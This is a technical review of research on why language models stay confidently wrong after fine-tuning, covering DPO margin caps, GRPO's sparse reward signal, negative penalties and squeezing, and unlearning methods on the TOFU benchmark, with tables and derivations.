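|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 14.1 times | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 35.4 times | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 15.7 times | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 10.0 times | 3.2% | 10.5% |
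| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 19.8 times | 3.7% | 23.5% |

The tuned models were also confident in many more correct answers, but confident errors increased much faster. Two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors and confirmed that 98.6% were real mistakes.

When Huang and colleagues sampled ten new answers to each of these questions at a temperature of 0.7, the model repeated the same false name for 68.4% of the confident errors, so occasional bad luck in decoding is an unlikely explanation. The repetition is also partly a result of how they chose the errors, since an answer with a probability of 0.86 will appear in most samples. In a separate test of 1,000 confident errors, sampling produced the correct answer only about 7% of the time for Mistral-7B and 6% for Qwen3-8B.

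### How much the chat format contributes

Users normally reach an instruction-tuned model through a chat template, which marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. To test whether the template causes the extra confidence, Huang and colleagues also gave three tuned models the question alone. The last column shows how much of the increase over the base model remained without the template.

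| Model | Base | Tuned, with template | Tuned, bare question | Increase remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 51% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 34% |

Without the template, confident errors were still 4 to 14 times as common as in the base models, so the template is not the whole cause. Huang and colleagues conclude that changes to the model's weights account for most of the effect, but their counts don't support this, because in two of the three models most of the increase disappeared when the template was removed. The base models also received an instruction and two solved examples, so the prompts still differed slightly. The counts for Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B differ from those in the main comparison, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

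*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares six base models with their tuned versions, using identical prompts containing multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Without the template, tuning raised the calibration error by an average of 13.1 points. Adding the template raised it by another 2.7, so most of the increase in this test came from the changed weights. Tuning also raised accuracy by 3.7 points without the template, which shows that a model can answer more questions correctly while its confidence becomes less reliable.

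### Which training stage adds the confidence

Huang and colleagues tested four stages of Tülu 3, a series built on Llama 3.1 8B. Its developers published every intermediate version, which is rare. The final stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the table, the lead is the average difference in logit between the two most likely first tokens of an answer.

| Stage | Confident errors | Share of questions | Confident correct answers | Lead of the top token |
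|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63 | 0.28% | 6.5% | 1.26 |
| After SFT | 258 | 1.16% | 13.3% | 1.47 |
| After DPO | 621 | 2.79% | 21.3% | 1.78 |
| After reinforcement learning | 852 | 3.83% | 24.6% | 2.02 |

Every stage added confident errors, and DPO added the most. Answers were about three tokens long throughout, so changes in length can't explain the trend.

Answer length affects the results for Zephyr, a series based on Mistral-7B. Confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after SFT, then rose to 655 after DPO. The SFT model answered in whole sentences, and its uncertainty about ordinary words such as "the" and "official" lowered the average token probability. With a threshold of 0.80 instead of 0.95, the SFT model had more confident errors than the base model (1,473 against 1,341). For long answers, average token probability partly reflects certainty about wording rather than about the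 fact.

### Where in the network the wrong answer takes the lead

Language models of this type are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. A technique called the logit lens applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to show which token would score highest at that point. Huang and colleagues used it on confident answers from Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers. The top token's lead stayed close to zero up to layer 26, then grew to more than four logits within a few layers. On average, the token that finished on top ranked first from layer 28 onward for wrong answers and from layer 27 onward for correct ones.

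The large final lead is expected because the experiment included only answers that ended with high confidence. The experiment also shows that the lead appears late and develops in much the same way for true and false answers.

The rank of the correct answer better shows how entrenched an error is. On TriviaQA, the first token of the correct answer had a median rank of 6 in Mistral-7B and 5 in Qwen3-8B. On PopQA, the median was 42 in Mistral-7B and 16 in Qwen3-8B, so the correct answer often ranked far below the top for obscure facts. In Mistral-7B, the wrong token's logit was on average 9.8 higher than the correct token's, a gap that makes the wrong token about 18,000 times as probable.

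Many of the errors resemble the Sydney example. When prompted for the capital of Saskatchewan, Qwen3-8B output Saskatoon, the province's largest city, with a confidence of 0.987. The correct answer, Regina, ranked second at layer 16 but had dropped to fourteenth by the second-to-last layer. In the sample of 500 errors, 44% were closely related to the right answer, and another 32% were better-known alternatives. Both kinds could easily come from associations learned in pretraining.

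### Whether the errors were there before tuning

Huang and colleagues don't report what the base models answered on the questions where the tuned models were confidently wrong. We therefore can't tell whether each error was already the base model's top answer and became stronger during training, or whether the base model preferred another answer and training made the error dominant.

In the main comparison, tuning gave Qwen3-8B 1,718 more confident errors and 1,725 more errors overall, so the totals can't rule out that every additional confident error was a new mistake. A separate breakdown by dataset shows accuracy rising after tuning instead of falling, so even the direction of the overall change is unclear.

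*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) provides better evidence. It compares three base models with their tuned versions on 1,200 multiple-choice questions about common sense, taking the option a model gave the highest probability as its answer. The base and tuned versions chose the same option on at least 1,104 questions for Qwen2.5-7B, at least 1,065 for Llama-3.1-8B, and at least 904 for Mistral-7B.

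Proskurina and colleagues don't separate right answers from wrong ones, but their accuracy figures imply a minimum number of surviving errors. Llama's base version got about 350 questions wrong, and tuning changed its answer on at most 135, so at least about 215 errors survived. For Qwen, starting from the errors after tuning gives a higher minimum than starting from those before. The tuned model got 210 questions wrong, and at most 96 of those answers could be new, so at least 114 errors survived. These calculations assume that the accuracy figures cover the same 1,200 questions.

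| Model | Wrong before tuning | Same wrong answer after tuning | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 178 | At least 114 | At least 64% |
| Mistral-7B | 511 | At least 215 | At least 42% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 350 | At least 215 | At least 61% |

Tuning also increased certainty in many of these errors. It made Mistral-7B less certain of its choice among the options on only 2.2% of questions, or about 26, so the model must have become more certain of nearly all its surviving errors. It is reasonable to expect the same of many confident errors in the larger study, but open questions allow far more possible answers than a list of options, so the shares may differ.

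Both studies used general training that did not target the test questions. The errors survived because nothing in the data addressed them, or because other training accidentally reinforced them. Both studies are therefore weaker evidence that errors resist correction than the results of Xue and colleagues, who trained their models on the right answers.

### Putting a ceiling on the preference margin

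Huang and colleagues attribute much of the growth in confidence to DPO's gradient on each preference pair, which never quite reaches zero and so keeps widening the gap between the preferred and rejected responses. But widening that gap does not by itself widen the top answer's lead on other questions. Only one test question in their DPO experiments overlapped with the 3,000 preference pairs, so any effect on the rest had to spread through the network's shared parameters. Their theoretical analysis doesn't cover this spread, so the case for it depends on experiments.

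Their remedy is to cap the gap:

L = −log σ( min( β × Δ, M ) )

M = M₀ × exp( −γ × H / log V )

Δ is the expression in square brackets in the DPO loss. It measures how far the model has moved the pair apart since preference training began. H is the reference model's entropy, or uncertainty, over the first token of the response, and V is the vocabulary size. With the main settings, M₀ = 3.8 and γ = 1, the ceiling M is 3.8 when the reference model is certain and about 1.4 when it is as uncertain as possible.

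Once β × Δ reaches the ceiling, the loss stops changing and the pair no longer affects training. By then, DPO's push would have fallen to about 4% of its starting strength if the ceiling is 3.8, or 40% if it is 1.4. For pairs where the reference model is fairly certain, the ceiling removes only a weak push that would otherwise continue for a long time, so it should matter most in long training runs.

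The results for Mistral-7B fit this expectation. Before DPO, the instruction-tuned model made 1,615 confident errors.

| Epochs | Confident errors, DPO | Confident errors, capped | Accuracy, DPO | Accuracy, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| 3 | 1,890 | 1,612 | 46.8% | 47.5% |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 42.9% | 47.6% |

Compared with ordinary DPO, capping reduced confident errors by only 2.4% after one epoch and by as much as 35.3% after eight, when ordinary DPO was at its worst. Compared with the model before DPO, the capped version had 8% fewer confident errors after ten epochs, so capping mostly prevents new errors and does little to correct those left by earlier training. In an SFT version of LLaMA-3.1-8B, capping reduced confident errors from 132 to 94 after two epochs. It made no real difference in Qwen3-8B, where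 ordinary DPO did not widen the top token's lead.

A ceiling can also leave an error in place. With β = 0.1 and a ceiling of M = 3.8, the pair stops contributing after its log-ratio has moved by 38 nats. With M = 1.4, it stops after 14. If the rejected response started with a larger lead than that, it is still more likely than the preferred response when training on the pair ends. IPO's fixed target has the same drawback.

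### Supplying the answer and practising corrections

A model can correct some of its confident errors when the prompt contains the right answer. Huang and colleagues added passages or facts containing the answer to prompts on which Mistral-7B had been confidently wrong. After allowing for improvements due to the new prompt format alone, this corrected 57.3% of the errors, while 32.0% of the answers were still wrong. Asking the model to review its own answer without new information removed only 6.8%. The added passages don't change the model's weights, so the errors can return once the passages are removed from the prompt. The experiment doesn't show how easily training would correct the same errors.

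Another approach is to train a model to notice and fix its mistakes. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, using three small models on four-digit multiplication and simple Sudoku puzzles. They inserted wrong steps into 20% of the training solutions, each followed by a statement that it was a mistake and then by the correct step. They trained the models to produce the statement and the correction, but not the error.

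On multiplication, the Qwen model learned to correct 99% of inserted errors. It corrected only 40% of the errors that arose naturally in a version of the same model trained on clean solutions. It recognised 78% of those natural errors, so it often flagged a mistake without fixing it. In a quarter of the cases it failed to correct, it repeated the same wrong step. The other models did worse, and multiplication accuracy rose by less than 5 points in all three.

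The procedure for inserting mistakes could exactly reproduce at least 95% of a sample of natural errors, so unfamiliar errors don't explain the failure. Inserted and natural errors differ in their context. An inserted error usually replaces a step that the model would have got right, so to correct it the model only has to produce the step it would have generated anyway. Under greedy decoding, a natural error is already that step. Wu and colleagues likewise suggest that the wrong step remains the most likely one even after the model has flagged it.

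Training a model on corrections of its own errors may not be enough either. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) collected math mistakes made by Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, along with verified continuations that repaired them. Their baseline was self-distillation, in which a copy of the model that can see a worked solution guides the model's predictions. They then replaced 25%, 50% or 100% of the self-distillation updates with supervised fine-tuning on the corrections.

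Models that received more correction training had lower loss on unseen corrections. But when the models had to continue from a mistake, all three mixtures did worse than the baseline. Replacing every update with correction training also lowered average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, by 7.25 points in the smaller model and 2.42 in the larger, compared with no training. The recovery test could easily have missed a modest benefit, because it had only 25 questions for one model and 20 for the other, and the untrained models already solved 86% to 92% of them.

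Teacher forcing may explain why the loss improved but recovery did not. The later tokens of a correction can become much more probable while its first token remains less probable than the token that continues the mistake.

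## Reinforcement learning when almost every sampled answer is wrong

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses an automatic check instead of supplied answers, so the model must produce a correct answer before training can reinforce it. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, for example, Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026) had a model write its solution to each physics problem as a short Python function, which received a reward of 1 if it passed every test case and 0 otherwise. A dominant error can leave this kind of training with few correct answers to reinforce, because most samples repeat the error and receive no reward.

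### The expected update is a scaled-down SFT update

Training tries to raise the expected reward, which is the average reward of the model's sampled answers:

J = Σ p(k) r(k)

Here r(k) is the reward for answer k. For single-token answers, differentiating through the softmax gives the formula that Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, use as their starting point:

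∂J/∂z(k) = p(k) × ( r(k) − J )

An answer's logit rises if its reward is above average and falls if it is below, in proportion to the answer's probability. If only the correct answer c earns a reward, J is simply p(c). The correct answer's logit then changes by p(c) × (1 − p(c)), and a wrong answer's by −p(k) × p(c). With the label y(k) from the SFT calculation, one formula covers both:

∂J/∂z(k) = p(c) × ( y(k) − p(k) )

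The bracketed term is the SFT update, so the expected reinforcement learning update is the SFT update multiplied by the correct answer's probability. The same relation holds for the weights of a real network, because the gradient of p(c) equals p(c) times the gradient of log p(c).

When responses are longer, many different texts can end in the correct result. The expected update is then the total probability of those texts multiplied by the average SFT update on them. Woodward and colleagues likewise show that the correct samples contribute a term with the same form as the SFT loss on those samples.

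Suppose the correct answer has probability 0.001, the dominant error has 0.95, and many other answers share the remaining 0.049.

| Answer | Probability | SFT update to logit | Expected update in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.001 | +0.999 | +0.000999 |
| Dominant error | 0.95 | −0.950 | −0.000950 |

Reinforcement learning starts out 1,000 times slower than SFT. With a step size of 0.5, SFT makes the correct answer the most probable on the ninth step, while reinforcement learning needs about 1,100 steps, even if it uses the exact expected update at every step. This is less than 1,000 times as many steps because reinforcement learning speeds up as the correct answer becomes more probable. Nearly half of the 1,100 steps pass before the correct answer's probability reaches 0.002.

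### Groups that give no signal

Real training estimates the expected update from a few samples. A group of 16 samples contains at least one correct answer with probability 1 − 0.999^16, or about 1.6%. In 44% of groups, all 16 samples give the dominant error. The trainer would need 693 samples for an even chance of drawing the correct answer at least once.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for this kind of training, compares each sample with the others for the same prompt. The advantage, which sets the direction and strength of the push on sample i, is

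A(i) = ( r(i) − mean reward ) / ( standard deviation of rewards + δ )

where δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If all 16 samples are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the rewards produce no update. The same happens if all 16 are right.

If one of the 16 samples is right, its advantage is about +3.87 and each wrong sample's is about −0.26. Dividing by the standard deviation gives a rare success extra weight. In the example, this makes the expected update about 3.9 times larger, so learning is initially about 260 times slower than SFT instead of 1,000 times. But all of that learning comes from about one group in 63.

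Some methods discard groups of sampled answers that all receive the same reward. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, does this so that every prompt it keeps contributes to the update (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *SPS*). But this also removes the prompts on which the model is most consistently wrong.

An update on one prompt can still help another, because the model uses the same parameters for both. Woodward and colleagues used GRPO to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, only on problems they had classed as easy. Accuracy rose from 39.4% to 54.1% on unseen easy problems and from 26.7% to 43.2% on medium problems, but only from 0.3% to 1.2% on hard ones. At a success rate of 0.3%, their groups of 32 samples would contain a correct answer only 9% of the time. Training on the hard problems would therefore have started with very little signal.

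### Plateaus, and a trap that partial credit can create

Slow escape from a wrong answer is a general property of softmax models trained on expected reward. In *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues studied a case with one better answer and several equally bad ones, which matches right-or-wrong rewards. The time to escape grew in inverse proportion to the better answer's initial probability. They also proved that, with learning rates of up to 1, the escape time from some starting points is at least a constant divided by that probability. Larger learning rates and normalised gradients did not work well as remedies, even in simple problems.

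"Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax" proposes replacing the softmax with the escort transform. In one version, the factor p(k) in the update becomes its square root. For a probability of 0.001, the square root is 0.032, about 30 times as large. The paper's main illustration had only three possible actions, far fewer than the number of tokens in a language model's vocabulary.

Giving partial credit to supply the missing signal can make the problem worse. In an example from the *Global Convergence Rates* paper, three answers earn rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the model starts by giving them probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. Training moves the model from the worst answer to the second-best one, where it stays for more than 7,000 steps. If the first two probabilities are swapped, the model comes close to the best answer within 100 steps. A reward of 0.9 for a program that passes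 nine out of ten tests could cause a similar delay.

Mei and Osband (2026) explain the mechanism in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*. The worst answer pulls the average reward below the second-best answer's reward of 0.9, so the second-best answer is better than average. Because it is also the most probable answer, its logit can rise faster than the best answer's. In this example, once the second-best answer dominates, the best answer's probability grows relative to it only if the best answer is at least four times as probable as the worst.

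This trap doesn't occur with right-or-wrong rewards, because no wrong answer can score above average. The exact expected update always lowers the dominant error's logit and raises the correct answer's, though it may do so slowly.

Mei and Osband's remedy gives less weight to below-average answers, and in its extreme form ignores them. Near a wrong answer, the escape time can be exponential, but with this change it grows only with the logarithm of that answer's initial lead. The remedy doesn't help with right-or-wrong rewards, where ignoring the wrong answers makes the expected update slightly smaller without changing its direction. The guarantee also assumes separate logits for each situation, and they give a counterexample in which shared parameters break it.

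### What penalties on the model's own errors do

The expected update depends on the rewards only through r(k) − J, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change it. Scoring wrong answers −1 and right answers 0 therefore gives the same expected update as scoring them 0 and 1. Under the first scheme, only wrong samples produce an update, so training only on the model's errors raises the probability of the correct answer as fast, on average, as rewarding its correct answers.

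This seems to contradict the squeezing effect, in which penalizing an unlikely answer strengthens the most likely one. The table resolves the conflict for the example above. It shows, to a first approximation, the relative change in the correct answer's probability after a penalty on one sample with a step size of 0.1.

| Penalised sample | Share of samples | Effect on the correct answer's probability |
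|---|---|---|
| Dominant error | 95% | Rises by 0.5% |
| One of the rare errors | 4.9% | Falls by 9% |

Penalizing the dominant error helps only a little, because the push on its logit is just 0.05, while penalizing a rare error does much more damage through squeezing. But on-policy sampling draws the dominant error about 19 times as often, which just outweighs that damage and leaves an average gain of about 0.02% per sample.

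The balance is so fine that a few extra rare errors in a small group of sampled answers are enough to lower the correct answer's probability. It also depends on sampling from the current model and weighting all errors equally. If the trainer reuses old samples after the model has changed, or gives unlikely errors extra weight, the harmful updates can outweigh the helpful ones.

### Accuracy over one sample and over many

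If reinforcement learning strengthens dominant errors on some problems, the model should become unable to solve them even with many attempts. Researchers look for this with pass@K, the share of problems for which at least one of K samples is correct. Pass@K can fall while pass@1, the average accuracy of a single sample, improves.

In *Anchored Policy Optimization*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained three models with GRPO on mathematics problems and tested them on five benchmarks. They drew 256 samples per problem for the three competition benchmarks and 16 for the two larger ones. Each table cell gives average accuracy over one sample, then over many.

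| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with KL penalty | Anchored method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.4% / 71.9% | 42.7% / 70.6% | 37.8% / 72.9% | 43.6% / 73.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.7% / 77.0% | 48.7% / 76.6% | 44.5% / 75.1% | 50.7% / 78.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 18.8% / 55.1% | 25.1% / 43.8% | 22.0% / 47.0% | 25.5% / 47.1% |

GRPO improved single-sample accuracy in all three models. It barely changed the Qwen models' accuracy over many samples, but lowered Llama's by 11 points. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the share of problems that Llama solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 30% to 10%. Llama now produced only wrong answers to some problems it had previously solved, although the scores don't show whether each of these problems had one dominant error.

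Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to two effects. Rewarding one correct token lowers the probability of every other token, including valid alternatives. Penalising a wrong token then does little to restore them, because each alternative's logit rises only in proportion to its current probability. Once an alternative is too rare to appear among the samples, training can no longer reward it.

When the penalised token is the dominant error, lowering its logit makes a rare correct answer more likely, even if the correct answer's own logit hardly moves. The argument about penalties is therefore too pessimistic in this case. But the effect shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the error. If the error has probability 0.999, a penalty at step size 1 lowers its logit by only 0.001.

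When a sampled response is wrong, Wang and colleagues' remedy, anchored policy optimization, lowers the probability of each token in the response. It also raises the combined probability of the reference model's eight most likely tokens at that position, excluding the penalised one. Adding this second adjustment raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's single-sample accuracy from 48.9% to 50.7%. Wang and colleagues compared settings on the same benchmarks they used for the main results, so the gain may be somewhat overstated.

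The pull does not specifically favour correct tokens. If the penalised token is a rare error, the eight favoured tokens can include the dominant error, and the pull raises its logit far more than a rare correct token's. The method also recovered only part of what Llama had lost, leaving accuracy over many samples 8 points below the untrained model's.

An ordinary KL penalty keeps the model close to the reference model. Compared with plain GRPO, it reduced single-sample accuracy in all three models but improved accuracy over many samples in two of them. The reference model contains the dominant errors as well as the correct alternatives, so staying close to it preserves both.

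### Training on unlikely responses between rounds

Huo and colleagues also blame squeezing for the limited gains over many samples. Their method, SPS (steering probability squeezing), alternates GRPO with a short phase that raises the probability of some of the model's own recent responses, mainly unlikely ones. In practice this phase resembles SFT on those responses, many of which are wrong. The principle is the same as in Ren and Sutherland's idea of training on rejected responses before DPO.

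Two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math were trained on 3,000, 5,000 or 10,000 questions and tested on five olympiad-level competitions. The table gives average accuracy across the competitions, first over one sample, then over 128.

| Model and number of training questions | Before training | GRPO | SPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, 3,000 | 3.0% / 40.0% | 3.1% / 36.7% | 3.0% / 42.0% |
| 1.5B, 5,000 | 3.0% / 40.0% | 3.0% / 36.0% | 3.1% / 45.3% |
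| 1.5B, 10,000 | 3.0% / 40.0% | 2.9% / 37.3% | 3.8% / 45.3% |
| 7B, 3,000 | 2.4% / 34.7% | 9.2% / 48.0% | 9.1% / 50.0% |
| 7B, 5,000 | 2.4% / 34.7% | 8.7% / 50.7% | 5.6% / 48.7% |
| 7B, 10,000 | 2.4% / 34.7% | 8.6% / 47.3% | 7.3% / 51.3% |

SPS beat GRPO over 128 samples in five of the six comparisons. In the larger model, though, it was less accurate over one sample every time, and with 5,000 questions it was worse on both measures. One problem is worth about 0.7 points in these averages, so a 2-point lead is only about three problems.

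GRPO itself narrowed the range of problems the 1.5B model could solve but considerably widened it for the 7B model. Huo and colleagues suggest that squeezing is worse in smaller models because their predictions start out more concentrated. Size alone can't be the reason, because another 1.5B model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, scored at least as well on every competition after GRPO as before.

The paper's direct evidence for squeezing is weak. On AIME 2024 problems, the average log-probability of the greedy response rose from −124.3 to −122.4 after GRPO, a small change for a whole response, and was −124.3 after SPS. On AIME 2025, the reported values for GRPO, SPS and a third method are identical to seven decimal places, which suggests a mistake in the table. GRPO's responses were also no more alike than the original model's, with average similarity scores of 88.2 and 88.3. SPS lowered the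 score to 86.8, so it may increase variety for reasons other than reversing a collapse. The extra phase in SPS used a learning rate 1,000 times smaller than the main training, so it is harder to tell how much that phase contributed.

### When negative samples help

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu et al., 2025) presents penalties more favourably. Wang and colleagues tested its method, which emphasises wrong samples, on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It scored 48.6% with one sample and 77.4% with many, compared with 48.7% and 76.6% for ordinary GRPO. Emphasising errors therefore did not reduce the range of problems the model could solve, as it should have if penalties were always harmful. The many-sample advantage over GRPO is small, and much of it comes from a single extra problem on AIME 2024.

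The results are compatible if a penalty's effect depends on the penalised answer's current probability. Penalties work best when the samples come from the current model, the dominant error is common but not almost certain (with a probability of, say, 0.6 rather than 0.999), and the correct answer is among the most likely alternatives. If another error becomes the most likely answer, it will soon appear among the samples and be penalised too. This is an advantage over DPO on a fixed dataset. Penalties are more likely to entrench an error when the model is already very confident, or when the penalised responses are old or unusual.

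The updates also depend on how the method calculates advantages. GRPO gives no penalty when every sample in a group is wrong, so it can neither weaken the dominant error on that prompt nor squeeze probability towards it. A fixed penalty for each wrong answer would still produce updates, but in the example where the correct answer has probability 0.001, their average benefit is tiny and individual updates can do harm.

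### Errors before and after training

Woodward and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each of 80 easy validation problems before GRPO training and another 100 afterwards. On the 20 problems that improved most, the number of wrong solutions fell from 1,378 to 480. Another language model classified the mistakes in those solutions. Major factual errors, such as a misremembered property of a matrix, fell from 0.59 to 0.37 per wrong solution. Mathematical, logical and coding errors stayed at similar rates per wrong solution, though their total numbers fell.

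Choosing the 20 most improved problems makes the reduction look larger than it was overall. The accuracy figures for all 80 problems imply about 4,850 wrong solutions before training and 3,670 afterwards. On the other 60 problems, the number therefore fell by only about 8%, from roughly 3,470 to 3,190. The classification covers types of mistake, so it can't show whether the same wrong final answer remained the most common on a given problem.

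SFT on a stronger model's solutions did better than GRPO on these problems. Woodward and colleagues fine-tuned the same starting model on correct solutions from Qwen3-30B-A3B. The share of easy validation problems that the model solved at least once in five attempts rose from 65.5% to 79.9%, compared with 71.5% after GRPO. The derivation predicts this if some correct solutions were too rare for the model to find by sampling, although the teacher's solutions also contained reasoning that the smaller model might never have produced. On problems adapted from research papers, GRPO did better, raising single-sample accuracy from 19.1% to 25.0%, compared with 19.5% after SFT.

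## Removing one answer and getting its paraphrase

Machine unlearning is further training that makes a model stop giving particular content, such as private facts, copyrighted text or instructions for making weapons. The content may be true, so "error" here means any answer the developer wants removed. Retraining the model without the relevant data would remove the content, but usually costs too much. Developers instead train the finished model on a forget set of prompts and answers, often alongside a retain set of ordinary examples that protects its other abilities. Most methods penalise the answers in the forget set without specifying a replacement, so they directly test what replaces a suppressed answer.

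Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, found that the replacement often has the same content in different words.

### Two ways to penalise a text

Gradient ascent is SFT in reverse. For a text y in the forget set, it minimises

L = log p(y)

This penalty never fades, so gradient ascent without a retain set reduced a model's general-ability score to zero and its output to noise in *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026). A common variant, gradient difference, adds ordinary SFT on the retain set.

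Negative preference optimization (NPO) minimises

L = (2/β) × log( 1 + ( p(y) / r(y) )^β )

where r is the model before unlearning. This is DPO's penalty on a rejected response, with no chosen response to balance it. If ρ is the ratio p(y)/r(y), NPO multiplies the gradient-ascent update by 2ρ^β / (1 + ρ^β). The factor starts at 1 and shrinks as the text becomes less likely. With β = 0.1, it is 0.24 once the text has lost 20 nats. NPO therefore damages the model less, but it applies the penalty to the same text and names no replacement either.

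### A surviving string and a surviving meaning

In the Australian example, every answer was one word, so penalising "Sydney" penalised the only way of giving that answer. A full-sentence answer can be reworded in many ways. Suppose a model has four possible answers to a question about the language an author writes in, and a trainer applies gradient ascent to the first, with a step size of 1. The probabilities are invented.

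| Answer | Before | After three steps | After six steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She typically writes her books in English" (penalised) | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| "She mainly writes in English" | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| "She writes in Mandarin" | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| "She writes in Japanese" | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| *Either answer that says English* | *0.85* | *0.70* | *0.80* |

The penalised sentence now has almost no probability, yet the model still outputs English as the answer 80% of the time. If the other three answers had kept their relative proportions, the rewording would have ended with a probability of about 0.50. It reaches 0.79 because of the squeezing effect, which dominates once the penalised sentence is no longer the most likely.

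An error survives as a *string* if its exact wording is still the most probable answer, and as a *meaning* if the answers that express it still have more total probability than those that express any other meaning. In the table, the error survives only as a meaning.

A paraphrase replaces the removed answer only if it was already a likely alternative. *ReLearn* (2025) describes this for single tokens. In a Llama 2 model that gave several tokens a high probability, NPO made the second most likely token the most likely. In a Gemma model with only one likely token, the same kind of training spread the probability over random tokens. Confident models may therefore be more likely to produce nonsense than a paraphrase.

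### Where the metrics recorded success

Li and colleagues worked mainly with TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about invented authors, so a model can know about them only from fine-tuning on the benchmark. The researchers fine-tuned Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, then tried to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of the material.

When asked in which language the author Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes, the original model replied that she writes in English to reach a global audience. After NPO, the 1-billion-parameter model's greedy answer was "She mainly writes in English." The probability score for the original text fell from 0.98 to 0.06, and ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the original, fell from 1.00 to 0.20. Both scores indicate successful unlearning, although the model still answers that she writes in English.

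Gradient ascent scored even better, with probability and ROUGE-L both at zero, because it destroyed the model. The model answered every question, including one about which city contains the Acropolis, by repeating the word "always".

To see where the probability went under NPO, Li and colleagues generated a range of answers from the original model and sorted them by likelihood. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated how close each answer was in meaning to the text being removed. The most likely fifth were the closest. During unlearning, both NPO and gradient ascent at first made this group more probable. Its probability stayed high under NPO, but under gradient ascent it later collapsed along with that of the other answers. NPO's final answers were nearly as close in meaning to the removed text as this group, and much closer than those of a model retrained without the data.

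Comparing against the retrained model matters because some apparent leaks are only good guesses. Li and colleagues print seven further NPO answers from the 8-billion-parameter model as examples of surviving content. In at least three of them, the question already supplies most of what the answer repeats. One question asks how an author's childhood in Taipei inspired his work on sustainability, and any fluent model could reply that Taipei influenced his writing on sustainability. A much stronger example is a question asking for a book by a certain author, which the model answered with "The Village That Vanished", the exact invented title it was supposed to forget.

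### Penalising the model's own likely answers

The proposed remedy, which Li and colleagues call bootstrapping, also penalises the model's most likely outputs, its "beliefs". The sequence version samples complete answers from the model, favouring confident ones, and adds them to the forget set. In the four-answer example, it would soon sample and penalise "She mainly writes in English" too.

The token version works inside the loss. At each position it divides the penalty between the labelled token, with weight 1 − λ, and the model's k most likely tokens, with total weight λ. The change in the logit of token i is proportional to

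p(i) − (1 − λ) × y(i) − λ × q(i)

where y(i) is 1 for the labelled token and 0 for the rest, and q is the model's own distribution, restricted to the top k tokens and rescaled to sum to one.

Li and colleagues present this as a way to suppress the alternatives, but the formula gives it little power to do so. If the top k tokens hold nearly all the probability, q is almost the same as p, and the expression reduces to (1 − λ) × (p(i) − y(i)). That is ordinary gradient ascent with a smaller step. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the best settings were λ = 0.2 and k = 10. With those values, the logit of a likely alternative falls only if the top ten tokens together have less than 20% of the probability. (An optional temperature on q would change this.)

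In their measurements, however, likely rewordings lost probability steadily under both versions. Some of this loss could come from parameters that different contexts share or from the retain set, which the formula doesn't cover. A weaker penalty alone probably doesn't explain the token version's results, because gradient difference still scored lower when Li and colleagues tried different balances between forgetting and retention.

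The sequence version has a related weakness. Penalising all of a model's own samples equally has no effect on average, for the same reason that adding a constant to every reward has none in reinforcement learning. The extra penalty moves probability in a consistent direction only if the samples come from an earlier state of the model or disproportionately from the most likely answers, as they would with low-temperature sampling.

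### Gains on TOFU

The table gives results for removing 10% of TOFU. The forgetting score combines four measures of how thoroughly the model has forgotten the text, and the utility score combines general ability with fluency. Higher scores are better on both.

| Method | Forgetting, 1B | Utility, 1B | Forgetting, 8B | Utility, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.73 |
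| Retrained without the data | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Gradient difference | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| NPO | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Bootstrapping, token version | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Bootstrapping, sequence version | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

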